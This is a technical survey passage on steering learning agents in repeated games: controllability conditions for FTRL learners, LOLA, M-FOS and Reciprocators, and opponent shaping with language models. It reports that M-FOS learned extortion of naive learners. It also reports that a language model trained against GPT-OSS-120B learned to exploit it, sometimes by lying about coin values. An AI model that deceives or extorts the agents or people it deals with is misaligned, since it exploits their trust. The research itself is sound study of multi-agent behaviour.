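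Assos and colleagues describe a harsher example from auctions, a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues in which a seller faces a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm. The seller can extract the full welfare from the sale, leaving the buyer with essentially nothing. A buyer that reasoned strategically would not lose this much to the seller.

In the two-provider game, however, steering can help the learner. At the mixed equilibrium, each agent earns 3.6 on average. If the controlled agent always picks the fast provider, the learner loses a point each time it picks that provider too, so a learner with a regret of 100 does this at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds. Collisions almost disappear, and the learner averages at least 3.99.

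A learner can protect itself from the two-stage plan by using an algorithm with no swap regret, and Deng and colleagues cite an efficient method for converting any no-regret algorithm into one. But such an algorithm does not protect it against an ordinary Stackelberg commitment, so the learner in the commitment game would still earn about 0.6. A stronger regret guarantee can also reduce the learner's reward. Brown and colleagues show that in some games, a player facing an opponent with no swap regret does at least as well with ordinary no-regret learning as with no-swap-regret learning, and may do better. Collina and colleagues report a result by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider that is more favourable to algorithms with no swap regret. For a player that must choose its learning algorithm before knowing the opponent's payoffs, these algorithms are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other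 algorithm does better against some opponents without doing worse against others.

An algorithm designed for one kind of game can give the learner more protection. Assos and colleagues mention a bidding algorithm for first-price auctions, by Kumar and colleagues (2024), that has no regret and is also robust against a strategic seller.

A player that knows the payoffs may do better by not learning at all. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost all games without a pure equilibrium, if both players use algorithms with no swap regret, at least one would gain by switching to its Stackelberg strategy, so the two algorithms are not in equilibrium. Zero-sum games are an important exception. A player can also gain by committing in some games that have a pure equilibrium, as the leader does in the commitment game.

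## Which behaviours one player can bring learners to

An interested party may care more about what the learner does than about its own agent's payoff. For example, it might want a routing program to send 30 per cent of its traffic over a second road while a bridge is closed, whether or not that split is an equilibrium or gives anyone a high payoff. A payoff guarantee doesn't establish whether the agent can bring the program to that split. Control theorists study such questions under the name *controllability*.

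### States, inputs and attainable sets

A control system has a *state* x, which changes over time, and a *control input* u, which somebody chooses. The state follows dx/dt = f(x, u), where f gives the direction and speed of its movement. The *attainable set* R(x₀) contains every state that the system can reach from the starting state x₀ in finite time under some choice of inputs.

The system is *globally controllable*, or simply controllable, if R(x₀) is the whole state space for every x₀. It is *locally controllable* if, for every x₀, R(x₀) contains all the states within some small distance of x₀. A car that can only drive forwards is not controllable on a straight road, because it cannot return to a point it has passed. It is controllable on a ring road, but it has to go all the way round to reach a point one metre behind it. However little time it has, a *small-time locally controllable*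 system can reach every state within some distance of its starting state, so it needs no such detours.

If the state space is connected, local controllability implies global controllability. A proof must rule out the possibility that each move covers less distance than the last, so that a chain of moves stalls before the target. Boscain, Cannarsa and colleagues (2021) do this in *Local controllability does imply global controllability*. Control theorists had treated versions of the result as folklore.

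### Steering one learner to any mix

Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, apply these ideas to a learner that uses FTRL, the family of running-total algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. The state x is the learner's mixed strategy and the input u is the controlled agent's mixed strategy. The payoffs stay fixed. Time runs continuously, so the learner's running totals S grow at a rate instead of jumping once per round:

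dS/dt = Au

Here A is the table of the learner's payoffs, with a row for each of its actions and a column for each of the controlled agent's. Adding the same amount to every action's total payoff leaves an FTRL learner's strategy unchanged, so only the differences between totals matter. Zhang, Du and Dong therefore subtract from each entry of A the average of its column. Each column of the resulting *projected* payoff matrix shows how one of the controlled agent's actions changes these differences.

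A *neutralising strategy* is a mixed strategy of the controlled agent that gives all the learner's actions the same expected payoff. While the controlled agent plays it, the learner is indifferent between its actions and keeps whatever strategy it already has.

Their theorem covers fully mixed strategies, which give every action a positive probability. The controlled agent can steer a learner with n actions from any fully mixed strategy to any other if and only if the controlled agent has a fully mixed neutralising strategy and the projected payoff matrix has rank n − 1. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the controlled agent can push the totals, and it must be n − 1 because n totals have n − 1 independent differences.

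The neutralising strategy is necessary because without it the learner cannot reach some states. Each of the controlled agent's actions pushes the learner's totals in a direction that can be represented by an arrow. A mixed strategy pushes along the weighted average of the arrows. If no fully mixed strategy makes the arrows cancel, they all point to one side of some line or plane, or lie along it. Some weighted sum of the learner's totals then never falls, so the learner cannot move to any state where that sum is lower.

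The rank condition rules out sums that never change. For example, if two of the learner's actions always have the same payoff, the controlled agent cannot change the difference between their total payoffs.

When both conditions hold, the controlled agent can start from its neutralising strategy and adjust the probabilities slightly to push the learner in any direction. The system is therefore small-time locally controllable, and global controllability follows. The neutralising strategy has to be fully mixed because the controlled agent cannot lower a probability that is already zero. With a multiplicative-weights learner, the controlled agent can hold a single mixed strategy that moves the totals in a straight line to the target, provided it has enough time.

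The conditions also imply that the controlled agent needs at least as many actions as the learner. If m arrows cancel, each is a combination of the others, so they cover at most m − 1 independent directions. The controlled agent can still benefit from a learner that it cannot steer everywhere. It did so in the last section's game with Top and Bottom, where it had two actions and the learner had three.

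### Four games

In rock-paper-scissors, a win pays the learner 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The controlled agent's three actions change the learner's totals as follows:

| Controlled agent plays | Rock's total | Paper's total | Scissors' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **Paper** | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Scissors** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Playing each action a third of the time cancels the pushes, and the rank is 2, so the controlled agent can steer the learner to any fully mixed strategy. Zhang, Du and Dong show that this holds for any tie payoff between −1 and 1.

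Suppose a multiplicative-weights learner with a learning rate of 0.01 starts with equal probabilities, and the interested party wants it to play rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each. Rock's total payoff must then exceed each of the others by ln 2/0.01, or about 69 points. The controlled agent can produce this lead by playing rock for 23 units of time and scissors for 46, in either order. If it then mixes evenly among the three actions, the learner's probabilities stay the same.

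Zhang, Du and Dong change one payoff so that the learner gets 3 instead of 0 when both play scissors. The only neutralising strategy is then (2/3, 0, 1/3), which gives each of the learner's actions an expected payoff of 1/3 but never uses paper. The learner is no longer steerable everywhere, although the rank is still 2.

The total for paper plus the total for scissors, minus twice the total for rock, can never fall. It rises by 3 when the controlled agent plays paper and doesn't change when the agent plays rock or scissors. For a multiplicative-weights learner that starts with equal probabilities, the square of the probability of rock can therefore never exceed the product of the other two probabilities. The learner will never play rock more than a third of the time, so the target of one half can't be reached.

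Zhang, Du and Dong don't discuss the commitment game or the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, but a short calculation settles both. In the commitment game, L gains a point on R when the controlled agent plays U and loses one when it plays D. If the controlled agent plays U with probability p, L's lead over R changes at the rate

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The even mix is neutralising and fully mixed, and the rank is 1, as required for a learner with two actions, so the learner is steerable. With a learning rate of 0.01, 220 units of U take the learner from an even mix to playing L 90 per cent of the time, and 439 units of D then reduce that to 10 per cent.

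The even mix is also the controlled agent's Stackelberg strategy in this game, but it leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged. With this mix, the controlled agent averages 3.3 per unit of time if the learner plays R 90 per cent of the time, and 1.7 if the learner plays it 10 per cent of the time. To approach its Stackelberg value of 3.5, the controlled agent must first move the learner towards R by playing D more than half the time.

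In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, −10, 10 and −5, defection gives the learner 8 more than cooperation if the controlled agent cooperates and 5 more if it defects. If the controlled agent cooperates with probability q, cooperation's lead changes at the rate −5 − 3q, which is always negative. No neutralising strategy exists, so the learner is not steerable. The controlled agent can only choose how fast the learner turns to defection. With a learning rate of 0.01 again, a learner that starts at an even mix cooperates about 8 per cent of the time after 50 units of time if the controlled agent always defects, and 2 per cent if it always cooperates.

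For a learner with two actions, the test is whether the controlled agent has, for each of them, an action that favours it. Of Brafman and Tennenholtz's four classes of teaching problem, only the class that can be solved with a constant action passes this test.

A game that fails the test can still allow some control, because controllability requires every target to be reachable from every start. In the prisoner's dilemma, an interested party that wanted defection would get it. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, it can bring learners to any fully mixed strategy that doesn't require the one-way quantity to fall.

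### Why cooperation can still be taught

Brafman and Tennenholtz taught students to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which seems to contradict this result. They succeeded because of how the students learned. The payoffs in their game were different, but defecting still gave a student 3 or 7 more than cooperating, depending on what the teacher did.

An FTRL learner credits every action with what it would have earned. If both players cooperate in their game, it adds 10 to its total for cooperation and 13 to its total for defection. The blind Q-learner updates only the action it took, so the same round moves its value for cooperation towards 10 and leaves its value for defection unchanged. If the teacher matches its moves, the Q-learner compares the 10 it gets when both cooperate with the −6 it gets when both defect. The FTRL learner instead compares its two actions against the same teacher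 move, and defection always earns more in that comparison.

Students that remember past play can also learn that defecting now leads the teacher to defect next. Brafman and Tennenholtz's quick predictor for tit-for-tat suggests that this would teach them to cooperate even with the payoffs 2, −10, 10 and −5, since its value at a discount factor of 0.9 is 11.3, above the threshold of 8. So the payoff table alone doesn't determine whether a controlled agent can bring about cooperation.

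### Several learners at once

Two learners can be harder to steer than one, even if the controlled agent can steer each one alone. Suppose the agent plays the commitment game with two identical learners that don't affect each other. Each of the agent's actions changes both learners' leads by the same amount, so the difference between the leads stays constant. If the learners start with the same strategy, they will always have the same strategy.

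When learners do affect each other, the controlled agent can sometimes reach more states by the order of its moves. Zhang, Du and Dong construct a game with three learners, each with two actions, and a controlled agent with three. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which learners 1, 2 and 3 play their first action. The controlled agent's probabilities are u₁, u₂ and u₃. If the learners use FTRL with the squared regulariser from the last section, they move as follows:

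da/dt = u₁ − u₂

db/dt = u₂ − u₃

dc/dt = a(u₂ − u₃) − b(u₁ − u₂)

The controlled agent has two independent quantities to choose, u₁ − u₂ and u₂ − u₃, but the state has three coordinates. It can move learner 1 or learner 2 directly. Learner 3 moves too, but if the controlled agent raises a and then lowers it again, c returns to its starting value. The same is true of b. Interleaving the two movements gives a different result:

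| Step | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| **Raise a** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| **Raise b** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| **Lower a** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| **Lower b** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

Learners 1 and 2 are back where they started, but learner 3 now plays its first action 52 per cent of the time. Repeating the loop moves it further, and taking the steps in reverse order moves it back. Each step needs only a small change in the controlled agent's strategy. For example, the mix (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) raises a by 0.1 in one unit of time and leaves b unchanged.

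The *Lie bracket* measures this effect. If X and Y are the movements produced by two inputs, their bracket is

[X, Y] = (DY)X − (DX)Y

where DX and DY are the matrices of derivatives, which show how each movement changes from one state to another. Here X = (1, 0, −b) and Y = (0, 1, a), and their bracket is (0, 0, 2). A loop with steps of size s therefore changes c by 2s², which is 0.02 when s is 0.1. If neither movement depended on the state, the bracket would be zero and the order would make no difference. This is why brackets play no role with a single learner, whose totals each action pushes in the same way in every state.

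Zhang, Du and Dong give two sets of conditions that guarantee controllability with several learners. Both include a *Lie rank condition*, which requires that the movements the controlled agent can produce by varying its strategy, together with their brackets and the brackets of those brackets, span every direction in every fully mixed state. In the three-learner game, X, Y and their bracket span all three directions.

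One theorem combines this with a *uniformly neutralising* strategy, a fully mixed strategy that makes every learner indifferent whatever the others do. The even mix has this property in the three-learner game, so the controlled agent can steer all three learners to any combination of fully mixed strategies. This requirement is hard to meet because the same strategy must neutralise every learner in every state.

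The other theorem allows the learners to keep moving while the controlled agent mixes evenly, as long as every path eventually returns to its starting point, just as a forward-only car can reach a point behind it by driving around the ring road. In Zhang, Du and Dong's example, two learners play a zero-sum game, and the controlled agent's action selects one of three payoff tables. Under an even mix, the average table is matching pennies, in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. Learners that follow *replicator dynamics*, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, circle endlessly around the equilibrium of that game. No strategy of the controlled agent neutralises both learners in every state, but the agent can use the circling to bring them to states that it could not reach directly.

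These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the controlled agent might still be able to steer learners in a game that satisfies neither. They also apply only once someone has written down how every learner's payoffs depend on all the others. (Networks in which a few leaders move many followers belong to "Moving flocks, crowds and conventions with a few controlled agents".)

*Lie algebra structure of fitness and replicator control* (Raju and Krishnaprasad, 2020) had already derived bracket conditions for one type of learning dynamics, replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how the mix of types in a population changes. In that model, the input acts on the fitness of each type, whereas Zhang, Du and Dong use the strategy of a player in the game as the input.

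### How long steering takes

Zhang, Du and Dong's theorems give no upper bound on the time or cost of reaching a target. Suppose the learner in the modified rock-paper-scissors game gets 2.9 instead of 3 when both play scissors. The neutralising strategy then uses paper about 1 per cent of the time, so it is fully mixed and the learner is steerable everywhere. But when the controlled agent plays scissors, the one-way quantity now falls by only 0.1 per unit of time. Bringing the learner to play rock half the time takes about 4,090 units, compared with 69 in the ordinary game. For an interested party with a deadline, the two modified games may be practically the same.

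Targets near a pure strategy also take longer to reach. In the commitment game, a multiplicative-weights learner with a learning rate of 0.01 needs L to lead by 460 points before it plays L 99 per cent of the time, and by 691 points before it plays L 99.9 per cent of the time. It never reaches 100 per cent, so Zhang, Du and Dong leave out pure strategies, though learners with other regularisers may be able to reach them.

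The controlled agent must also know the learner's payoffs and algorithm. If it knows the algorithm, it can sometimes use Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar's method to recover the payoff differences, which are all that the projected matrix contains. Small errors matter when a neutralising strategy is close to the edge. For example, estimating a true payoff of 3 as 2.9 would lead to the wrong conclusion that the controlled agent can steer the learner everywhere.

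### Rounds and disturbances

Real games usually proceed in rounds rather than in continuous time. This changes little for a single multiplicative-weights learner that sees the controlled agent's probabilities, because its totals add up as they would in continuous time. If the learner sees only actions, the controlled agent can move the totals only in fixed steps. In the commitment game with a learning rate of 0.01, each action changes L's lead by one point and the learner's probability of L by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

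Choosing actions at random makes it harder for the controlled agent to keep the learner's behaviour steady. Suppose the learner is playing L 90 per cent of the time and the controlled agent chooses between U and D by tossing a coin. After 10,000 rounds, L's lead will typically have risen or fallen by about 100 points, which puts the learner's probability of playing L at about 96 or 77 per cent. The controlled agent can avoid this by alternating U and D, so that the lead never changes by more than a point.

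Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, analyse systems that change state in rounds and are subject to disturbances. They call a system *strongly* locally controllable if, from any state, a suitable input can move it to any other state within a fixed distance ρ in one round. In a *weakly* locally controllable system, this distance is ρ times the current state's distance to the edge of the state space, so it shrinks near the edge.

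When an adversary chooses the disturbances, the extra loss under strong local controllability is at most proportional to their total size divided by ρ. But under weak local controllability, control can fail completely if a single disturbance can cover more than ρ/(1 + ρ) of the remaining distance to the edge, or about 9 per cent when ρ is 0.1. The adversary can then push the state towards the edge faster than the controller can bring it back, and losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if the disturbances add up to only a fixed amount.

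Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden apply this to a learner that uses online gradient descent. After each round, the learner adds a small multiple of each action's payoff to that action's probability, then moves to the nearest valid mixed strategy. They assume that the controlled agent has more actions than the learner and can give it any combination of payoffs, positive or negative, up to a certain size. This assumption is stronger than Zhang, Du and Dong's conditions because it requires the controlled agent to be able to push the learner in every direction with at least a minimum strength.

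In a game of T rounds, the learner's step size is proportional to 1/√T, so the controlled agent can move the learner from any mixed strategy to any other in a number of rounds proportional to √T, which is a small share of a long game. The payoffs can change during the game, since the method treats each change in the learner's payoffs as a disturbance.

The controlled agent's total shortfall against the best fixed pair of strategies for both players grows roughly with √T plus the size of these changes. This is a strong benchmark, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that the result requires the controlled agent's payoff to depend almost entirely on what the learner does. The controlled agent can then choose its actions purely for their effect on the learner.

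Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give another algorithm for systems whose response to inputs is unknown. It makes small test moves and keeps updating a local estimate of the response. The response must not change over time, and the controller must start with a known input that keeps the state nearly still. In a game, this input would be an approximately neutralising strategy.

### Reaching a behaviour and profiting from it

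If the controlled agent's own payoff matters too, it has to consider how the learner reaches a behaviour as well as which behaviour it reaches. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) studies a learner that follows replicator dynamics. The learner's state depends only on how much time the controlled agent has spent on each action, but the controlled agent's payoff can also depend on the order of those actions.

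In Overman's smallest example, the controlled agent has a training action and a harvesting action. Training gives the controlled agent no reward, but gives the learner a reward of 1 for its second action and 0 for its first. Harvesting gives the controlled agent a reward of 1 whenever the learner plays its second action, and gives the learner nothing. Suppose the game lasts 400 units of time, the learning rate is 0.01, and the learner starts out equally likely to play either action. If the controlled agent only harvests, it earns 200, and no other fixed mix of the two actions earns more. If it trains for 79 units and then harvests for 321, it earns about 221. If it harvests for 321 units and then trains for 79, the learner ends in the same state, but the controlled agent earns only about 160.

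This learner fails the controllability test because the controlled agent can push it towards the learner's second action but never back. The controlled agent still benefits, since it only needs to push the learner towards that action.

In *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, Guo and Mu (2023) study which order of actions across rounds is most profitable against a multiplicative-weights learner in two-by-two zero-sum games. In larger games, the best plan can be much harder to find. Overman studies games in which the two players' payoffs in each cell add up to the product of a number for the row and a number for the column. Computers can quickly find a Nash equilibrium of such a game. They can also quickly test whether the controlled agent can steer a single learner everywhere, since the test requires only a linear program and a rank calculation. But Overman proves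 that computing the controlled agent's highest possible payoff against the learner is NP-hard, even to within 0.1. The problem remains NP-hard when the controlled agent has to use the same mixed strategy throughout, so the difficulty does not come from timing.

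## Policies trained to shape how others learn

Computing the best plan against a learner can be intractable, but an interested party can instead train the controlled agent to find a good plan by trial and error. In *opponent shaping*, the training objective includes the effect of the controlled agent's behaviour on the other agents' next updates. "Opponent" here means any other agent, even one that may share interests with the controlled agent. A *naive learner*, by contrast, adjusts to the other agents' current behaviour as if it were fixed.

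### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards, which depend on both sets of parameters. A naive learner moves its parameters in the direction that raises its own reward fastest:

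change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

Here δ is the step size and ∇₁ stands for the derivatives with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise the reward it will get after the other agent has taken one naive step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

If the other agent's step is small, this is approximately

V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

The second term is what agent 1 gains from agent 2's step. Agent 1 can influence that step, because ∇₂V₂ depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues differentiate Δθ₂ with respect to θ₁, treat ∇₂V₁ as fixed, and get the LOLA update:

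change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 2's behaviour affects agent 1's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's behaviour affects the direction of agent 2's learning. Their product moves agent 1 towards policies under which agent 2 learns to do what benefits agent 1.

A simplified version of their repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why this can produce reciprocity. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 2. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability r if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and defects otherwise. Their average payoffs in a long game are

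V₁ = −2 + 2y − ry

V₂ = −2 − y + 2ry

The derivative of V₁ with respect to r is −y. If agent 1 learns naively, r falls, because returning cooperation costs agent 1 something and gains it nothing as long as y stays the same. But y doesn't stay the same. The derivative of V₂ with respect to y is 2r − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate more whenever r is above one half. LOLA takes this into account by adding η × (2 − r) × 2 to agent 1's derivative, which becomes

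−y + 2η(2 − r)

If r, y and η are all 0.5, this equals 1, so agent 1 becomes more reciprocal instead of less.

In the full experiment, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of naive learners did so 20.8 per cent of the time and averaged −1.98, close to the score for constant defection. Nobody had programmed tit-for-tat into the agents, and its appearance surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

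### Where one step is not enough

LOLA requires the controlled agent to know the other agent's parameters, payoff function and learning rule. It can estimate the parameters from the other agent's actions, but with worse results. Foerster and colleagues tested both versions in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid and earn a point for each coin they pick up, but lose two points whenever the other agent takes a coin of their colour. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and those that had to estimate them about 60 per cent. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that the computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large language models.

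LOLA also undervalues effects that take many updates to appear. In the simplified game, suppose agent 2's real step size is 0.02 and agent 1 uses this value for η. With r at one half, agent 1's derivative is −y + 0.06, so agent 1 starts to give up reciprocity once agent 2 cooperates more than 6 per cent of the time. Continuing to reciprocate would benefit agent 1 in the long run, but not within a single update. Agent 1 could use a larger η, but its prediction would then not match agent 2's real step.

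LOLA also has a problem when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. Suppose two agents take x and y units from a shared resource. Each earns 2 per unit it takes and loses (x + y)² from their combined depletion of the resource. Two naive learners stop when the total reaches 1, and each earns 0 if they share it equally. A LOLA agent takes more because it predicts that the other will cut back, as a naive learner does. But if both agents use LOLA with η at 0.1, the total settles at 1.25 and each earns about −0.31.

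Later methods were designed to fix this. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores the dependence on θ₁ that Foerster and colleagues had dropped from ∇₂V₁. Its method moves between LOLA and a more stable rule, and has strong convergence guarantees according to *LOQA* (2024). COLA trains a neural network to find a pair of updates in which each agent correctly anticipates the other's update.

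### Treating a learning run as one game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, look further ahead by treating the other agent's entire learning run as one long game, the *meta-game*. Their method, M-FOS, trains a *meta-policy* that chooses a new policy for the controlled agent after each episode of the ordinary game:

1. Give both agents fresh starting policies.
2. Let them play one episode.
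3. Let the other agent update its policy with its own learning algorithm.
4. Feed the two policies, or a record of play, to the meta-policy, which chooses the controlled agent's next policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the learning run ends, which takes 100 episodes in the simplest games.
6. Adjust the meta-policy to raise the controlled agent's total reward over the run, then go back to step 1.

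The method doesn't need the other agent's learning rule or its derivatives, because the meta-policy learns from how the other agent's behaviour changes. Standard reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm can carry out step 6.

An agent that plans over a whole run can gain by building up cooperation and exploiting it later. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, suppose agent 2 starts at y = 0 and changes y by 0.02 × (2r − 1) per episode. If agent 1 always returns cooperation (r = 1), agent 2 learns to cooperate fully within 50 episodes. Agent 1 can then lower r to one half. Agent 2 has no incentive to change at that value, so it keeps cooperating. Agent 1 averages about −1.5 per episode over the first 50 and −0.5 after that, compared with −2 if it had always defected. Agent 2 ends up with −2 per episode, the same as under mutual defection.

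When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against naive learners, it learned this kind of extortion on its own. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it starts with tit-for-tat to encourage cooperation. In a round robin reported in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024), M-FOS averaged −0.65 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.88.

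M-FOS's behaviour in larger games is less clear. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* states that M-FOS guides a naive learner towards cooperation in the Coin Game. Zhou and colleagues found instead that M-FOS collected coins before the learner could reach them, which prevented the learner from learning. They also point out that training M-FOS requires repeatedly resetting the other agent to its starting policy, which a real competitor is unlikely to allow.

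Other methods simplify the controlled agent. SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), replaces M-FOS's two levels with a single recurrent network whose internal memory carries over between episodes. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) explain that shaping needs both memory of the current episode, called *history*, which lets the agent respond to recent moves, and memory of earlier episodes, called *context*, which reflects what the other agent has been learning. The Good Shepherd method (Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy that shapes learners while staying fixed during deployment.

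### Returning influence in kind

Zhou and colleagues avoid the meta-game with agents called *Reciprocators*. During training, a Reciprocator receives a bonus for raising the rewards of agents that have raised its own, and for lowering the rewards of agents that have lowered its own. This is still indirect control, because the other agents' payoff functions don't change.

The bonus depends on the *value influence* of each action, which is the other agent's expected return given that action, minus its expected return if the acting agent had drawn an action from its usual policy. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time, and ignore effects on later rounds. On average, the other agent gets 2 when the acting agent cooperates and 1 under the acting agent's usual policy, so cooperating has a value influence of 1 and defecting has a value influence of −1.

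The Reciprocator keeps a running balance of these influences:

new balance = old balance + the other's influence on it − its influence on the other

bonus = old balance × its influence on the other

If the other agent cooperates in the first round and the Reciprocator defects, the balance rises from 0 to 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets a bonus of 2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, which more than makes up for the reward it gives up by cooperating. If the Reciprocator had instead cooperated while the other agent defected, the balance would be −2 and the bonus would favour defection. Subtracting its own influence stops the Reciprocator from rewarding or punishing the other agent forever for the same action.

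In the round robin, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and a naive learner −1.06 when they played each other, while two naive learners playing each other averaged −1.98. M-FOS extorted the Reciprocator only slightly, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. In the Coin Game, two Reciprocators each earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's parameters.

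However, the cooperation can be unstable. Once a naive learner cooperates predictably, its actions no longer differ from its usual policy, so their value influence falls towards zero. The Reciprocator's ordinary reward then outweighs the bonus, and the Reciprocator starts to defect. This makes the learner defect more often, until the bonus brings cooperation back and the cycle repeats. The Reciprocator must also be able to observe the other agent's rewards.

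Reciprocators did less well in a later tournament, reported in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ranked first in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve, but last in the Coin Game and in Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag gives the highest reward, though only if both players hunt it. Lee, Wang and colleagues used Zhou and colleagues' released code because the published formula failed their reproduction test, and they also reported a problem with reproducing the Coin Game result.

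### Shaping language models while they learn

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model could shape another that was still learning. Both were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose an action by generating a single token. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, run in five parallel games. The learner updated its weights after each episode. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total reward over all five episodes. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's actions and a count of each outcome so far in the trial.

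| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

These are average rewards per round after training. The shaper also succeeded against learners that started by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. It cooperated for longer with the less cooperative learners before exploiting them. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come from extra information alone.

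In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned more than any extortion strategy of Press and Dyson's kind could, because those strategies leave the other player with at least its mutual-defection payoff. The learner could have scored at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and about 0 in matching pennies by choosing at random. Its much lower scores therefore partly reflect a weakness in how it learned. A no-regret learner would not have lost this much in a long game. The study used only one small model and very simple games.

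Piche and colleagues wanted to train language models that cooperate but are hard to exploit. They used Advantage Alignment, a cheaper form of shaping. The *advantage* of an action is how much more an agent can expect to earn after taking it than it could expect beforehand. Ordinary training makes agent 1's action at time t more likely if its advantage A₁(t) is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

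A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

where the sum runs over earlier times k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. If agent 1's only earlier advantage was 1, in the previous round, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.62, and training makes the action more likely. If the earlier advantage was −1, the total is −2.62, and training makes it less likely. Agent 1 thus learns to help agent 2 when things have been going well for agent 1, and to stop helping when they haven't. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) proves that LOLA does the same thing implicitly.

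Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on three games. Without the shaping term, the model always ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and earned 1 per round. With the term, it earned 2.96 against itself. In Trust-and-Split, two agents exchange messages and then divide some coins. The coins are usually worth more to one agent than to the other, but each agent knows only its own half of the information that determines who values them more. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 per round against themselves, out of a maximum of about 50, while agents with ordinary training earned 27.5.

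They then froze one of the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new agent against it to maximise its own reward. The new agent learned to cooperate, because the frozen agent's behaviour made cooperation the best response. When the new agent was instead trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, it learned to exploit that model, sometimes by lying about who valued the coins more. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts to train Olmo3 7B failed. The method also needs the other agents' advantages during training, though not afterwards.

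### What decides between extortion and cooperation

Whether shaping helps the learner depends partly on the shaper's own payoffs. In Stag Hunt, Garcia Segura and colleagues found that shaping helped both agents, because the best outcome for the shaper was also best for the learner. To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, they changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The learner, whose payoffs were unchanged, then earned 2.86 instead of the 1.00 it got with another naive learner. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs did not produce mutual cooperation, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated and the learner defected.

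In the simulations of companies and investors facing climate risk in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned to share the costs of reducing that risk, while ordinary learners did not coordinate. The paper attributes part of the method's success to a strong initial bias towards cooperation.

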